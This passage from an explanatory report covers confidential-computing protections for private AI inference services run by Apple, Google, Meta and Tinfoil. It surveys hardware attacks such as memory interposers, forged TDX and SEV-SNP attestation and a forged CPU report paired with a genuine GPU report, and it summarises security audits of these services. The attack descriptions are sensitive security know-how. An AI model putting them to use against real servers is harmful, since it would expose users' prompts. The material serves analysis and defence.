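Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet, separate from the transparency log of software releases. The ledger is a defence against supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with equipment before it enters service. For example, a technician might swap a failed server for one with a hidden extra chip. Apple has grounds to reject the new server if it is not in the ledger. If an accomplice adds it, the entry remains as evidence.

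A ledger cannot show whether a server had been tampered with before it was added. Apple also relies on factory scans and a certificate ceremony for its own nodes. Apple's announcement doesn't mention either measure for Google's hardware, or state whether outsiders can read the ledger.

For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, Apple also requires software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. For example, if Apple combined evidence from Intel and Titan, someone who had stolen an Intel signing key could forge the Intel report but would still need matching evidence from Titan. If each root had a 1% chance of failing in a given year and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing that year would be 0.01%.

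Failures of the two chips may well be related. Someone with physical access to a server can attack both, and a flaw in a shared standard could affect several vendors. Titan also belongs to Google, which runs the data center. If Google were dishonest, Titan's evidence would be worthless, and a pair that included Titan would protect users only as well as the other vendor's hardware.

InfoQ concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not be enough to break the chain. That goes further than Apple's announcement, which limits the rule to certain components without listing them or their vendors. It is therefore unclear, for instance, which second vendor vouches for the GPU's firmware.

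### A separate machine for the keys

The software that processes requests on Google Cloud has three further protections, which Apple adapted from its own nodes:

1. A dedicated process reads the incoming network data for each request. If a malformed request takes over that process, the attacker is still separated from the rest of the system.
2. Apple frequently restarts the inference software that requests share, so an intruder loses access and leftover data disappears.
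3. The attested private keys stay in a separate CVM that takes no outside input.

Keeping the private key in a separate CVM would limit the damage from a break-in like the one at NEAR AI, where an intruder took control of the inference program. Such an intruder could still read requests in progress, but could not copy the key from the inference program's memory and use it later to decrypt recorded requests or impersonate the server from another machine. The intruder might be able to ask the key CVM to decrypt requests during the break-in. Apple has not described how the two CVMs communicate, so it is hard to judge how well the design prevents this.

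### What a government could demand from Google

Google cannot replace the server program with one that copies prompts, because Apple devices accept only software Apple has approved. Sandhu raises the separate concern that a government might make a demand that Google has to obey but Apple does not.

Under such an order, Google could hand over encrypted traffic and give investigators physical access to the servers. To read prompts, the investigators would still have to defeat the hardware protections or get Apple to approve a malicious release. The move to Google Cloud therefore changes the risk of software attacks little, but it gives another company, and any government with power over that company, physical control of the machines.

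### Looking up records without revealing the query

Requests that use tools can also send information outside the protected servers. If a user asks about a building in a photograph, answering may require a record from an outside database, and the query could reveal where the user is. The contents page of Apple's Security Guide, which ConductAtlas recorded in July, lists a visual lookup feature that uses private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a record without revealing to the database's operator which one was fetched.

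In a simple textbook version, the database holds *n* records, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ, and the client wants record *j*. The client sends an encrypted number for every record: a one for record *j* and a zero for each of the others. It uses a form of encryption, Enc, that allows arithmetic on encrypted values. The server multiplies each record by its encrypted number and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot \mathrm{Enc}(b_i) = \mathrm{Enc}(d_j)$$

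The other records are multiplied by zero and drop out. The server processes every record in the same way, so it cannot determine which one the client wanted. This takes a lot of computation for large databases and does not work for an ordinary web search. Apple's privacy page, dated 14 September 2026, states that some requests use Search to get current information from the web.

### What Apple had delivered by October

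Apple said it would gradually add the full set of protections during a preview period in the summer of 2026, but it did not publish the order. NVIDIA announced in June that PCC was already using its GPUs, so Google Cloud may have handled requests before every protection was in place. In July, InfoQ described the system as cryptographic proof that no operator could access the data at any point, which was too strong a claim while Apple was still adding protections.

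Apple had not announced the end of the phase-in on its security blog by 9 October. The only new post since June introduced Apple Reference Image, the photograph-certification feature. Apple had also promised three things to outside researchers:

- **An updated Security Guide, due later in 2026.** The Guide's contents page changed on 7 July, but ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) classes this as expanded documentation of the existing design. None of the listed chapters mentions Google Cloud, Intel or NVIDIA, and the hardware chapter still describes custom-built servers. ConductAtlas recorded a minor change on 14 August and still had that version as the latest on 21 October.
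- **All the binaries.** Apple's blog had not announced their release by 9 October. Apple could publish them through its transparency log without a blog post, so this does not prove that they are missing. If Apple's usual 90-day limit applies, the files for a release logged on 8 June were due by 6 September.
- **Research tools and access to live nodes in a research mode.** Apple plans to offer the live nodes through its bug bounty programme. They matter more here than for Apple's own servers, because a virtual machine on a Mac cannot reproduce TDX, Titan or a Blackwell GPU. Apple's blog had not announced this access by 9 October either.

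Apple plans to release the Guide and the research programme by the end of December. Until it does, outsiders have to rely largely on announcements from Apple and its partners for information about the Google Cloud design.

Users get some notice that Google is involved. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* describes a prompt that asks for permission before certain features send data to Google Cloud. The prompt appears in iOS 27, and in iOS 26 for shape generation in Apple's iWork office apps. It does not show that these features run inside PCC, but a user could look for the request in the Apple Intelligence Report, an exportable list of requests that PCC has processed. Apple says it may collect the approximate size of a request and its response, the feature used and the time taken, but not the content or the user's identity.

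### Google's Private AI Compute

At the Confidential Computing Summit in June, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, proposed a scale for comparing private AI services. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes its four levels. Level 0 relies mainly on written policies. Level 1 adds a measured boot process and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 adds public verification and stops the operator from singling out a user. Level 3 also covers side channels and hardware tampering, and reduces trust in the cloud provider. Apple wrote the scale, and the top level closely matches Apple's own design, so the scale is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking.

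Google launched its own system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips designed for AI. Google describes a chain of trust with two main parts:

1. The user's device makes an encrypted connection to a front-end server, which runs in a CVM on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP.
2. The front-end server opens encrypted channels to the other services and to the model servers, which run on a hardened TPU platform with Titan chips. Google starts these services only after their attestation succeeds.

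As with Meta's service, the device relies on the first server to verify the machines behind it. AMD's hardware protects the front end, but the model processes the prompt on a platform whose AI chips and root of trust come from Google. PCC on Google Cloud also uses Titan, but Apple requires a second vendor for sensitive components.

The Hacker News (2025) reports that the security firm that reviewed Private AI Compute for Google found strong protection against malicious insiders and outsiders, but not against a decision by Google "as a whole organization" to expose user data.

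Google is now adding protection to the TPUs themselves. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* (15 November 2026) reports that the TPU 8tx, which it calls Google's first confidential TPU, uses AMD processors as hosts. It suggests that Google did not use its own Axion processor because the audited software for confidential computing runs only on x86 chips, which AMD and Intel make. If the 8tx is the first confidential TPU, Private AI Compute launched on TPUs without a confidential mode. The new chip does not by itself change the servers already in use.

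Google also plans to let Private AI Compute remember information about a user across devices, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026). This information has to be kept through restarts and software updates, whereas a server that deletes each request after processing it has to protect the data for only a few seconds. Users will therefore need to know who holds the keys to the stored information and which future software releases can read it.

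### Meta's Private Processing and Tinfoil

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp uses confidential virtual machines (CVMs) on AMD processors and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Meta relies on an outside log provider, whereas Apple runs its own log. Meta would need the provider's help or signing key to show one WhatsApp user a false version of the log.

Tinfoil, a much smaller company, runs mostly public models and publishes the code for its servers. It records the measurements of its releases in Sigstore, a public log that many open-source projects use. Developers can build Tinfoil's open-source client into their own programs, so they can check the measurements without relying on a web page that Tinfoil can change.

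Tinfoil also gives users more information about the model than the other services do, because anyone can recompute the hash it publishes for a public model's weights. This does not help a customer who needs a closed-weight model from a leading lab.

| Service | Hardware vendors | Who runs the log | Public source or binaries | Are the weights identified to the user? | Who performs the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
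| PCC on Apple chips | Apple | Apple | Binaries and selected source code | Covered by hashes, but the models are secret | Apple's software on the device |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | Apple | Open-source host software. Plan: all binaries | Not described in Apple's announcement | Apple's software on the device |
| Private AI Compute | AMD, Google | Google, which publishes a ledger | No full release of the server software | Not directly, because the device connects only to the front end | Google's software on the device, then the front-end server |
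| Private Processing | AMD, NVIDIA | An outside provider | Hashes in the log | Not directly, because the app checks only the first server | The WhatsApp app, then the first server |
| Tinfoil | AMD or Intel, NVIDIA | Sigstore | Source code | Yes, by a hash that anyone can recompute for public models | Tinfoil's open-source client |

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

OpenAI's private inference service was still a test in November 2026, and its zero-data-retention option is only a contractual promise.

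InfoQ reported in July that customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, had to accept 30-day data retention to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Bedrock had previously kept no data. Attestation could show which program stored the prompts and who could open them, but it could not make the service delete each prompt after answering it.

Microsoft mainly offers the components, renting out CVMs with confidential NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. A hospital could rent such a machine, load a public model and check the attestation itself. The hospital would have to choose the inference program, maintain the reference values and install every security update.

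Google Cloud sells similar components to customers other than Apple. InfoQ lists a preview of confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. It also lists open-source tools that encrypt a prompt on the user's device for a protected server and encrypt the server's reply. DigiCert, a certificate authority, provides attestation that does not depend on Google's verification. A company that builds a service from these parts can give its users the same kind of evidence as Apple does only if it publishes its server software and gives users a client that checks for that software.

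## Attacks on the hardware that attestation relies on

A stolen attestation key can harm everyone who relies on it, because its holder can sign a report that presents an ordinary computer as a confidential virtual machine (CVM) running approved software. The report has a valid signature and a certificate chain that leads to the manufacturer. The forger can include the client's random number and the ordinary computer's public key, so the checks on freshness and on the connection also pass. Checking the transparency log doesn't expose the forgery either, because the false report contains the measurement of a genuine release.

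Clients will accept attestation reports forged with a stolen key until the manufacturer learns of the theft and revokes the key's certificate. The forger also has to get users to connect to a fake server. That is easy for a dishonest provider, whose customers already send it their prompts, but an outside thief would first have to divert the customers' traffic.

### A genuine GPU and a fake CVM

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe in *TEE.fail* how they stole the key that an Intel server uses to certify the keys that sign its SGX and TDX reports. The server's attestation status was fully up to date. With the stolen key, the researchers could produce a valid report for any program on any computer.

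They also got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU. Their test used dstack, software from Phala for running containers in TDX machines, and had this result:

1. An ordinary computer presented a forged TDX report, so it appeared to be a CVM with approved software.
2. It also presented an attestation from a genuine NVIDIA GPU in a different computer.
3. Both reports passed, although the work ran without any hardware protection.

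The researchers did this with a language-model chat interface and a tool for hosting code notebooks. The GPU's report was true, but no CVM linked the GPU to the program that received the prompts. A forged AMD report would cause the same problem, since NVIDIA's design relies on the CPU's evidence regardless of which company makes the CPU.

### Boards between the processor and its memory

The researchers got the key by reading the server's memory traffic through an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. Memory encryption is meant to prevent this, but Intel's server processors use weaker encryption than its earlier PC processors with SGX, which could protect at most 512 megabytes. Intel gave up some guarantees in order to protect up to a terabyte.

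According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the PC version mixed in a value that changed with every write. On current servers, the ciphertext *C* depends only on the key *K*, the physical address *a* and the data *P*:

$$C = \mathrm{Enc}_K(a, P)$$

When memory encryption is deterministic, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program repeatedly writes "yes" or "no" to one address, an attacker who works out which ciphertext means "yes" can recognise that answer whenever it reappears. With enough of these matches, the attacker can reconstruct a secret key without breaking the cipher.

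Four attacks that use interposers, devices placed between the processor and its memory, came out within a year. WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it. All four require physical access to the server.

| Attack | Disclosed | Processors tested | Cost of parts | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
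| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to SGX memory and keys, and a way past AMD's attestation |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel's key for certifying reports, and signing keys from an AMD CVM |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 | Access to another customer's TDX machine, and forged TDX measurements |

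SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* attributes WireTap to researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, where most of the TEE.fail researchers also work. The attack took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The researchers used a forged attestation report to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential, and received a secret that the network shares only with attested machines.

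Battering RAM makes two memory addresses lead to the same location, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that looks harmless. The attack uses a board that costs under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, which developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. The board changes the addresses while the server is running, so it avoids the start-up checks that Intel and AMD had added against an earlier attack of this kind.

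TEE.fail extended the threat to the newer memory in servers that run confidential GPUs. Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs from second-hand parts. They tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also lists fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6. On the AMD machine, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program in a CVM even with AMD's "ciphertext hiding" on. That feature stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from reading it by tapping the wires.

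None of these boards can tap an H100's main memory, because that memory is in the same package as the GPU. Of the four attacks, only TEE.fail was shown to affect NVIDIA's attestation, and it did so through the CPU.

### Forging a measurement without a key

DDRop is more troubling for AI services because an attacker can use it to produce a false report without stealing a key. The processor can confirm that data in memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. The DDRop board drops chosen writes, so the processor keeps using old data that still decrypts correctly.

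De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, report two results against Intel TDX. In the default mode, a malicious host could switch another customer's CVM into debug mode, copy its memory in plain text and then restore the original state. The victim's attestation status did not change. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so if attempts are independent, five of them would succeed at least once with a probability of

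$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

The researchers could also start their own CVM with any software and replace its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The attack worked even in TDX's stronger optional mode, which adds a cryptographic integrity check. An inference provider could use it to run a program that saves every prompt while attesting that it runs the legitimate program in its public log. The provider could also add a genuine GPU's report, as in the TEE.fail test.

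To carry out the DDRop attack, an attacker needs control of the server's software and one brief visit to install an interposer board. After that, the attack runs entirely from software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, rather than only read data from it.

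### Attacks that need only software

A software attack would be more convenient for a dishonest operator because it could run on a thousand servers without anyone opening them. Several recent attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP need no interposer.

AMD designed its attestation keys so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Each chip contains a secret root seed, and permanent code in the chip hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form, if *s*₂₅₅ is the root seed, the code computes

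$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

and gives firmware with version number *i* the seed *s*ᵢ, from which the attestation key follows. Someone who breaks into version 3 can calculate the seeds for versions 2 and 1, but would have to reverse the hash function to get the one for version 4.

All of this depends on the root seed staying secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They could then sign valid reports for any firmware version, including a fully patched one. The attack requires control of the host and the ability to reinstall old firmware, both of which a server's operator has. A 2021 AMD security bulletin briefly described the flaw they exploited first, and AMD released fixes for it, but an attacker can reinstall firmware that predates the fixes. They demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it doesn't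 show that newer generations have the same weakness.

Two attacks from ETH Zurich target the startup of SEV-SNP, which relies on a table that records who owns each page of memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious start-up firmware could stop AMD's security processor from filling in this table properly. The host could then forge attestation reports or turn on debugging in a victim's CVM. *Mior* (2026) presents a separate flaw with similar results.

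To use Mior, an attacker must control the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) and the start-up firmware. The attack also requires a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which an AI server already has. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers could read and write a CVM's memory in all 1,000 attempts, and they also gave a malicious CVM the measurement of a harmless one. They tested a single Zen 5 processor and consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

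Other flaws leak or corrupt data without forging a report:

- **Skyfall.** *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover data that a CVM leaves in an AMD processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, though they had altered the test CVM so that it paused while the key was exposed. They say a real attacker could use a known technique to reach the same moment.
- **StackWarp.** idw's *StackWarp* (2026), an announcement from the German research centre CISPA, reports attacks that alter a program's behaviour inside some AMD CVMs. The researchers bypassed a password check and reconstructed an RSA private key from faulty signatures.
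- **TDXRay.** This tool lets a host trace which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine uses. Such patterns can reveal secrets if the program's choice of address depends on the data. AMD's *TDXRay* classes the techniques as known and outside the scope of its own protections.
- **A flaw in moving TDX machines.** A host could turn a CVM into a debuggable one while transferring it to another server, as SecurityWeek reported. Intel (2026) released firmware updates for this and related flaws in February.

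A host that can read a CVM's memory gets the prompts there, whatever protects the GPU.

### Does a threat from the operator include a screwdriver?

Intel and AMD accept that the memory attacks work but do not treat them as vulnerabilities. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) likewise treats WireTap and Battering RAM as out of scope. Intel's memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against replays, and Intel says it documented these limits in 2021.

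De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which houses the servers. A technician could install a board, someone could plant one during delivery, or a government could compel the operator to grant access. Chuang and colleagues find that, in practice, chip makers leave physical security to the operator, even though many services use their chips so that customers need not trust the operator.

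The vendors disclose this limit in their technical papers, but the researchers are right about what it means for customers. A company that keeps its own servers and advertises that it cannot read prompts is promising more than Intel and AMD do. The problem is worst on open networks that admit any machine with a valid report. WireTap advises such networks to require further permission before trusting a new machine. An inference marketplace that accepted sellers based on attestation alone would face the same problem.

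The dispute does not extend to Fabricked and Mior, because AMD's own threat model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted. SEV-SNP should therefore stop an operator who replaces that firmware, and AMD has issued or scheduled fixes.

### Patches and revocation

Patches can close the software flaws. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* say the company had already applied the Fabricked fix to its AMD-based CVMs, with no action needed from customers. A dishonest operator would leave the patch out, so it protects a remote user only if the verifier rejects older versions.

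AMD dated its fixes for Mior and Skyfall 12 August, but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. The server makers then have to build and distribute their own updates. Until they do, a verifier that required the complete fix would also reject honest servers.

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to replace the memory encryption by updating microcode, the updatable instructions inside the processor. Intel recommends its cryptographic integrity mode against attacks that manipulate memory addresses, such as Battering RAM. The mode also prevents DDRop's attack on other customers' CVMs, but it does not prevent an operator from forging the measurement of its own CVM. This forgery is the greater danger when the operator is the AI provider.

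Revocation helps only after someone notices a theft. A thief who used a key sparingly might never give the manufacturer a reason to revoke it, and revocation cannot recover prompts that users have already sent. With the Milan flaw, AMD could revoke the certificates of a chip whose seed had leaked, but any operator of a Milan server might have extracted its seed in secret, so a cautious verifier would have to reject the whole generation. In a DDRop attack, a machine signs false statements without its key being stolen, and revoking its certificate requires knowing which machine it is.

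### Proof of location and signs of tampering

An attestation report certifies the processor and what it loaded, but not where the processor is. Flashbots, a company that builds software for Ethereum, points out that an operator could run a correctly attested server in an uncontrolled basement. After TEE.fail, several projects therefore began to check location, or to accept only processors on a list of those they know are in secure buildings. Intel suggests that operators identify the platform certificates they hold, so that customers can see who controls a machine.

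These checks would exclude a machine in someone's home, and a verifier that accepts only listed processors would reject attestations signed with a key stolen from one. They do little against a data-centre employee, because the compromised processor is on the list. Rezabek (2026) also explicitly assumes that users trust the cloud provider to keep the machines physically secure and to issue correct certificates. The checks still help when an AI company rents its servers from a large cloud provider, because the company has no physical access to the hardware. If the company owns its data centre, users would have to trust the company itself on both points.

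Tamper detection could help with insiders. Apple seals its own PCC nodes and fits a switch that detects when someone opens them, but NVIDIA's and Intel's attestation reports do not cover the server's case or its memory slots. Detection from inside the machine has also become harder, because the DDRop board runs at full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might notice. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is protecting the back of the silicon, apparently in its programmable Versal chips and not in EPYC server processors. Even on EPYC, a shield on the chip would not stop a board in the memory slot.

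Attestation by several vendors, which Apple requires for some components on Google Cloud, helps only if all the evidence comes from the same machine. The TEE.fail test combined a forged Intel report with a genuine NVIDIA one, and a verifier that only counted vendors would have accepted the pair. A second chip on the same motherboard, with its own key and a secure link to the CPU, would be harder to imitate from another machine, but it would not necessarily detect an interposer.

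The lasting fix is memory encryption that produces fresh ciphertext for every write and detects replayed data. SGX had this on PCs, but doing it for a terabyte of memory without a large slowdown is still a research problem. Operators would also have to buy new processors.

### Signatures in chips already in use

Attestation could also fail without any attack on a server if someone broke the signature algorithm. AMD's attestation key uses ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, and AMD signs the certificates above it with RSA. Intel and NVIDIA use ECDSA for their attestation keys and certificates. A sufficiently large quantum computer or a new mathematical method could break both schemes. The attacker would calculate a private key from the public one and could then forge reports from anywhere. With a manufacturer's root key, the attacker could certify any number of processors that don't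 exist.

A manufacturer can easily issue new certificates that use another algorithm, and verifiers can update their software to accept them. But an H100's identity is an elliptic-curve key permanently stored in its fuses at the factory. New firmware could create a different kind of key, but if the fused key signed the new key's certificate, anyone who could break ECDSA could forge that certificate too. NVIDIA would need another way to recognise its genuine chips, such as registering each new key while the GPU was in a trusted place.

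AMD's root seed is only a secret number, so new firmware could in principle derive a different kind of key from it, and AMD could certify that key. But the code that checks the firmware's signature when the chip starts is permanent. If an attacker could forge that signature, the chip would load false firmware before any newer algorithm ran.

The Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is adding post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers, to its confidential computing. This could protect future servers, but not those already in data centres.

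The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods, so any effect on attestation is unknown. According to the companies, the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which rely on lattice problems and hash functions instead of elliptic curves or factoring.

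## What outside auditors and bug hunters have found

Few users will inspect a server program themselves, so they depend on other people to do it. AI companies hire security firms to review their code and design, and Apple also has an accounting firm examine how it prepares its servers. Independent researchers look for flaws too, sometimes hoping for a reward.

### NCC Group's review of Private AI Compute

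Google hired the security firm NCC Group in spring 2025 to review Private AI Compute, several months before launching it. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, according to its public summary, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025).

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| The overall architecture | 21 |
| Attestation and encryption between the device, the front end and the model servers | 20 |
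| The front-end server's code, the relay that hides users' addresses, the transparency log and the limits on outgoing data | 44 |
| The public summary | 15 |

The consultants did not review the phone apps or the AMD platform that protects the front end. They had to rely on Google for some other parts. For example, they had no access to Google's deployment system, so Google crashed three programs on purpose during a screen share to show that none left behind a copy of its memory, which could have contained prompts.

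NCC Group reported eleven findings, of which three were medium risk, four low risk and four informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws let an attacker make a program run out of memory, which could interrupt the service but would not expose a prompt.

The third concerns the relay, which Cloudflare and Fastly operate. A device first identifies itself to a Google server to get a blinded token, then sends its request through the relay, which hides the device's address from Google. If only one person asks for a token just before a single request arrives, Google can guess whose request it is. Heavy traffic makes such guesses unreliable, but someone who regularly uploads very large documents may still stand out. Anderson and colleagues consider timing attacks the most prominent privacy risk, partly because a lone insider could try one with little chance of detection. Google and a relay operator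 could also identify users by working together, most plausibly under a court order.

The transparency log was less mature. Google's tool for checking entries repeated whatever text it received, so an attacker could make it display a fake program as valid. The instructions did not explain how to confirm that a signing key was genuine, and their example did not check that an entry was in Sigstore's public log. NCC Group recorded these problems as observations, separate from the eleven findings.

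More fundamentally, only Google and the auditors it admitted to its internal systems could verify the components in use. Google published hashes of its server programs, but outsiders could not confirm that the servers were running those programs.

Anderson and colleagues also explain why Google as a company could still expose user data. The phone has a built-in public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts data for a front-end server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, which manages tasks across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. Google could therefore make Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies every prompt, and the phone would accept it.

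NCC Group thinks Google inevitably has this power because it designs the AI chips. The firm knows of no commercially reasonable protection that Google left out. The point about the chips is persuasive. But WhatsApp's app checks the front server's attestation itself, which makes a secretly modified server harder to hide. Google also plans to let outside experts inspect its attestation evidence.

The summary lists all eleven findings as "Reported" and records no retest. Google said it was working on the two memory problems and argued that traffic from many users already protects against the timing attack. It also said it had fixed the log-checking tool.

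### Two reviews of Private Processing

Meta had two firms examine Private Processing for WhatsApp before launch. Both had access to the source code and published their reports in August 2025.

Six consultants from Trail of Bits spent 12 person-weeks reviewing WhatsApp's Private Processing system in February 2025, plus five person-days checking Meta's fixes in April and May. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One was a missing random number that would have let an attacker reuse an old attestation report. Four others show how a server could pass the app's checks and still be unsafe.

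| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The confidential virtual machine (CVM) loaded some settings after the measurement | Use a setting to load a program that records every message | Accept only a fixed list of settings and restrict their values |
| The measurement left out tables in which the host describes the hardware | Invent a device that can read the CVM's memory | Include the tables' hash in the launch measurement |
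| The app believed the version number that AMD's firmware gave for itself | Run old firmware with a known flaw and report a newer version | Compare the number with AMD's signed certificate |
| The CVM did not check the GPU's attestation | Connect a GPU that would fail the check | Check the GPUs and switches before the service starts |

The first flaw would have let an insider run a malicious program inside a CVM with a valid measurement. In all four cases, the hardware worked correctly, but Meta's software either left something out of the measurement or failed to check a value properly. Trail of Bits expects other companies to make the same mistakes and says developers could find many of them by testing what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input.

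In a blog post about the audit, Trail of Bits says that Meta has patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. But the full report, by Hess and colleagues, lists six of the eight high-severity issues as resolved and two as only partly resolved.

Attestation did not establish whether a processor belonged to Meta, so an attacker who extracted the key from an AMD chip elsewhere could have used it to impersonate a WhatsApp server. Meta now publishes a hash of each approved chip's certificate in a log at Cloudflare. Outsiders can see whether Meta has approved a chip publicly known to be compromised, but they can't confirm where a chip is or whether someone has tampered with it.

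Outsiders also can't rebuild the CVM from source and get the same hash. Meta has made its builds easier to trace internally and moved part of the system to open-source software, but a researcher still can't verify a release by reading source code alone.

Meta left eight low-severity and informational issues unresolved and explained why in each case. For example, an observer can still estimate the length of an answer from the size of the encrypted data. The log also depends on the honesty of one outside company. Meta defends this dependence by pointing out that an attack would require two companies to cooperate.

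NCC Group's review of the same system took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025. In Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, the firm reports 21 findings and highlights three:

1. The host could add network connections to a CVM, through which private data might leave.
2. An attacker could keep using an old CVM release with known flaws, because the proof that it was in the log never expired.
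3. Meta itself supplied the encryption keys for connections through the relay, so it could have given one user a special key and recognised that user's requests.

Meta fixed all three. A log proof for a CVM now expires after three weeks, and the app gets the relay keys from Fastly.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) also reports the second and third problems, but none of the 28 titles in its list mentions network connections. The firms disagreed about the importance of the missing expiry date, which Trail of Bits rated as informational and NCC Group made one of its three main findings. Since two experienced teams with the source code produced different lists, a third would probably have found something more.

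| | Private AI Compute, NCC Group | Private Processing, NCC Group | Private Processing, Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 100 person-days | 115 person-days | 12 person-weeks |
| Findings | 11 | 21 | 28 |
| Fixed by the end of the review | None recorded | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | None recorded | None | 4 (2 high, 2 informational) |
| Not fixed, or risk accepted | All 11 listed as "Reported" | 5 (4 low, 1 informational) | 8 (3 low, 5 informational) |

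The totals do not show that Google's system is safer than Meta's. The audit firms use different rating scales, and Google and Meta agreed different scopes with their reviewers. More findings may also mean that the reviewers looked harder or had more code to look at.

Neither review of Private Processing tested physical attacks. Bakos Lang and colleagues judged hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log included device identities, because an attacker would need physical access, custom tools and advanced skills. That judgement looks weaker now, because two months later researchers disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack they built from second-hand parts. Hess and colleagues were more cautious and recommended seals that would reveal tampering with a server.

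Hired reviewers can read a company's unpublished code, question its engineers and test its fixes, but their reports quickly become outdated. Meta was still developing Private Processing during both reviews, and NCC Group warns that the version it examined may differ from the one Meta launched. Users can't tell from the reports whether a later release has introduced a flaw.

### An accounting firm's audit of Apple's procedures

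An iPhone trusts any node in Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) that has a valid certificate and logged software, so PCC depends on staff following the rules when they install a server. Because a code review does not reveal whether they do, Apple had the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) examine how it prepares nodes and issues their certificates.

In a SOC 3 report dated 4 February 2026, EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective from 31 July 2024 to 31 July 2025. SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports are audit reports that follow standards from the American accounting profession. A control is a procedure that prevents or catches mistakes, such as the rule that members of three teams must take part in a certificate ceremony. EY's opinion gives "reasonable assurance", so it does not rule out every error or fraud.

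EY assessed the controls for security, processing integrity and confidentiality. They include Apple's checks that a node arrives unchanged from the factory. EY's assessment covers a full year of operation, while the code reviews of Google's and Meta's systems covered the software at a particular time.

The audit leaves out much of what a user might want to know:

- the performance and integrity of Apple's AI services
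- Apple's wider programme for managing cybersecurity risks
- iPhones and other user devices, including their software
- physical security at the three companies that house some of the nodes.

The report also omits the details of EY's tests, such as how many ceremonies the auditors observed and how many nodes they sampled. EY wrote it only for Apple, certain business customers and members of a programme that gives security researchers special iPhones. Others may read it if they accept that they cannot rely on it.

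A newer report from EY (2026) reaches the same conclusion for 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026, with the same exclusions. That period ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud, and the report describes only nodes with Apple chips. It gives no assurance about the Intel and NVIDIA hardware in Google's data centres.

### A flaw in the program that sets up Apple's nodes

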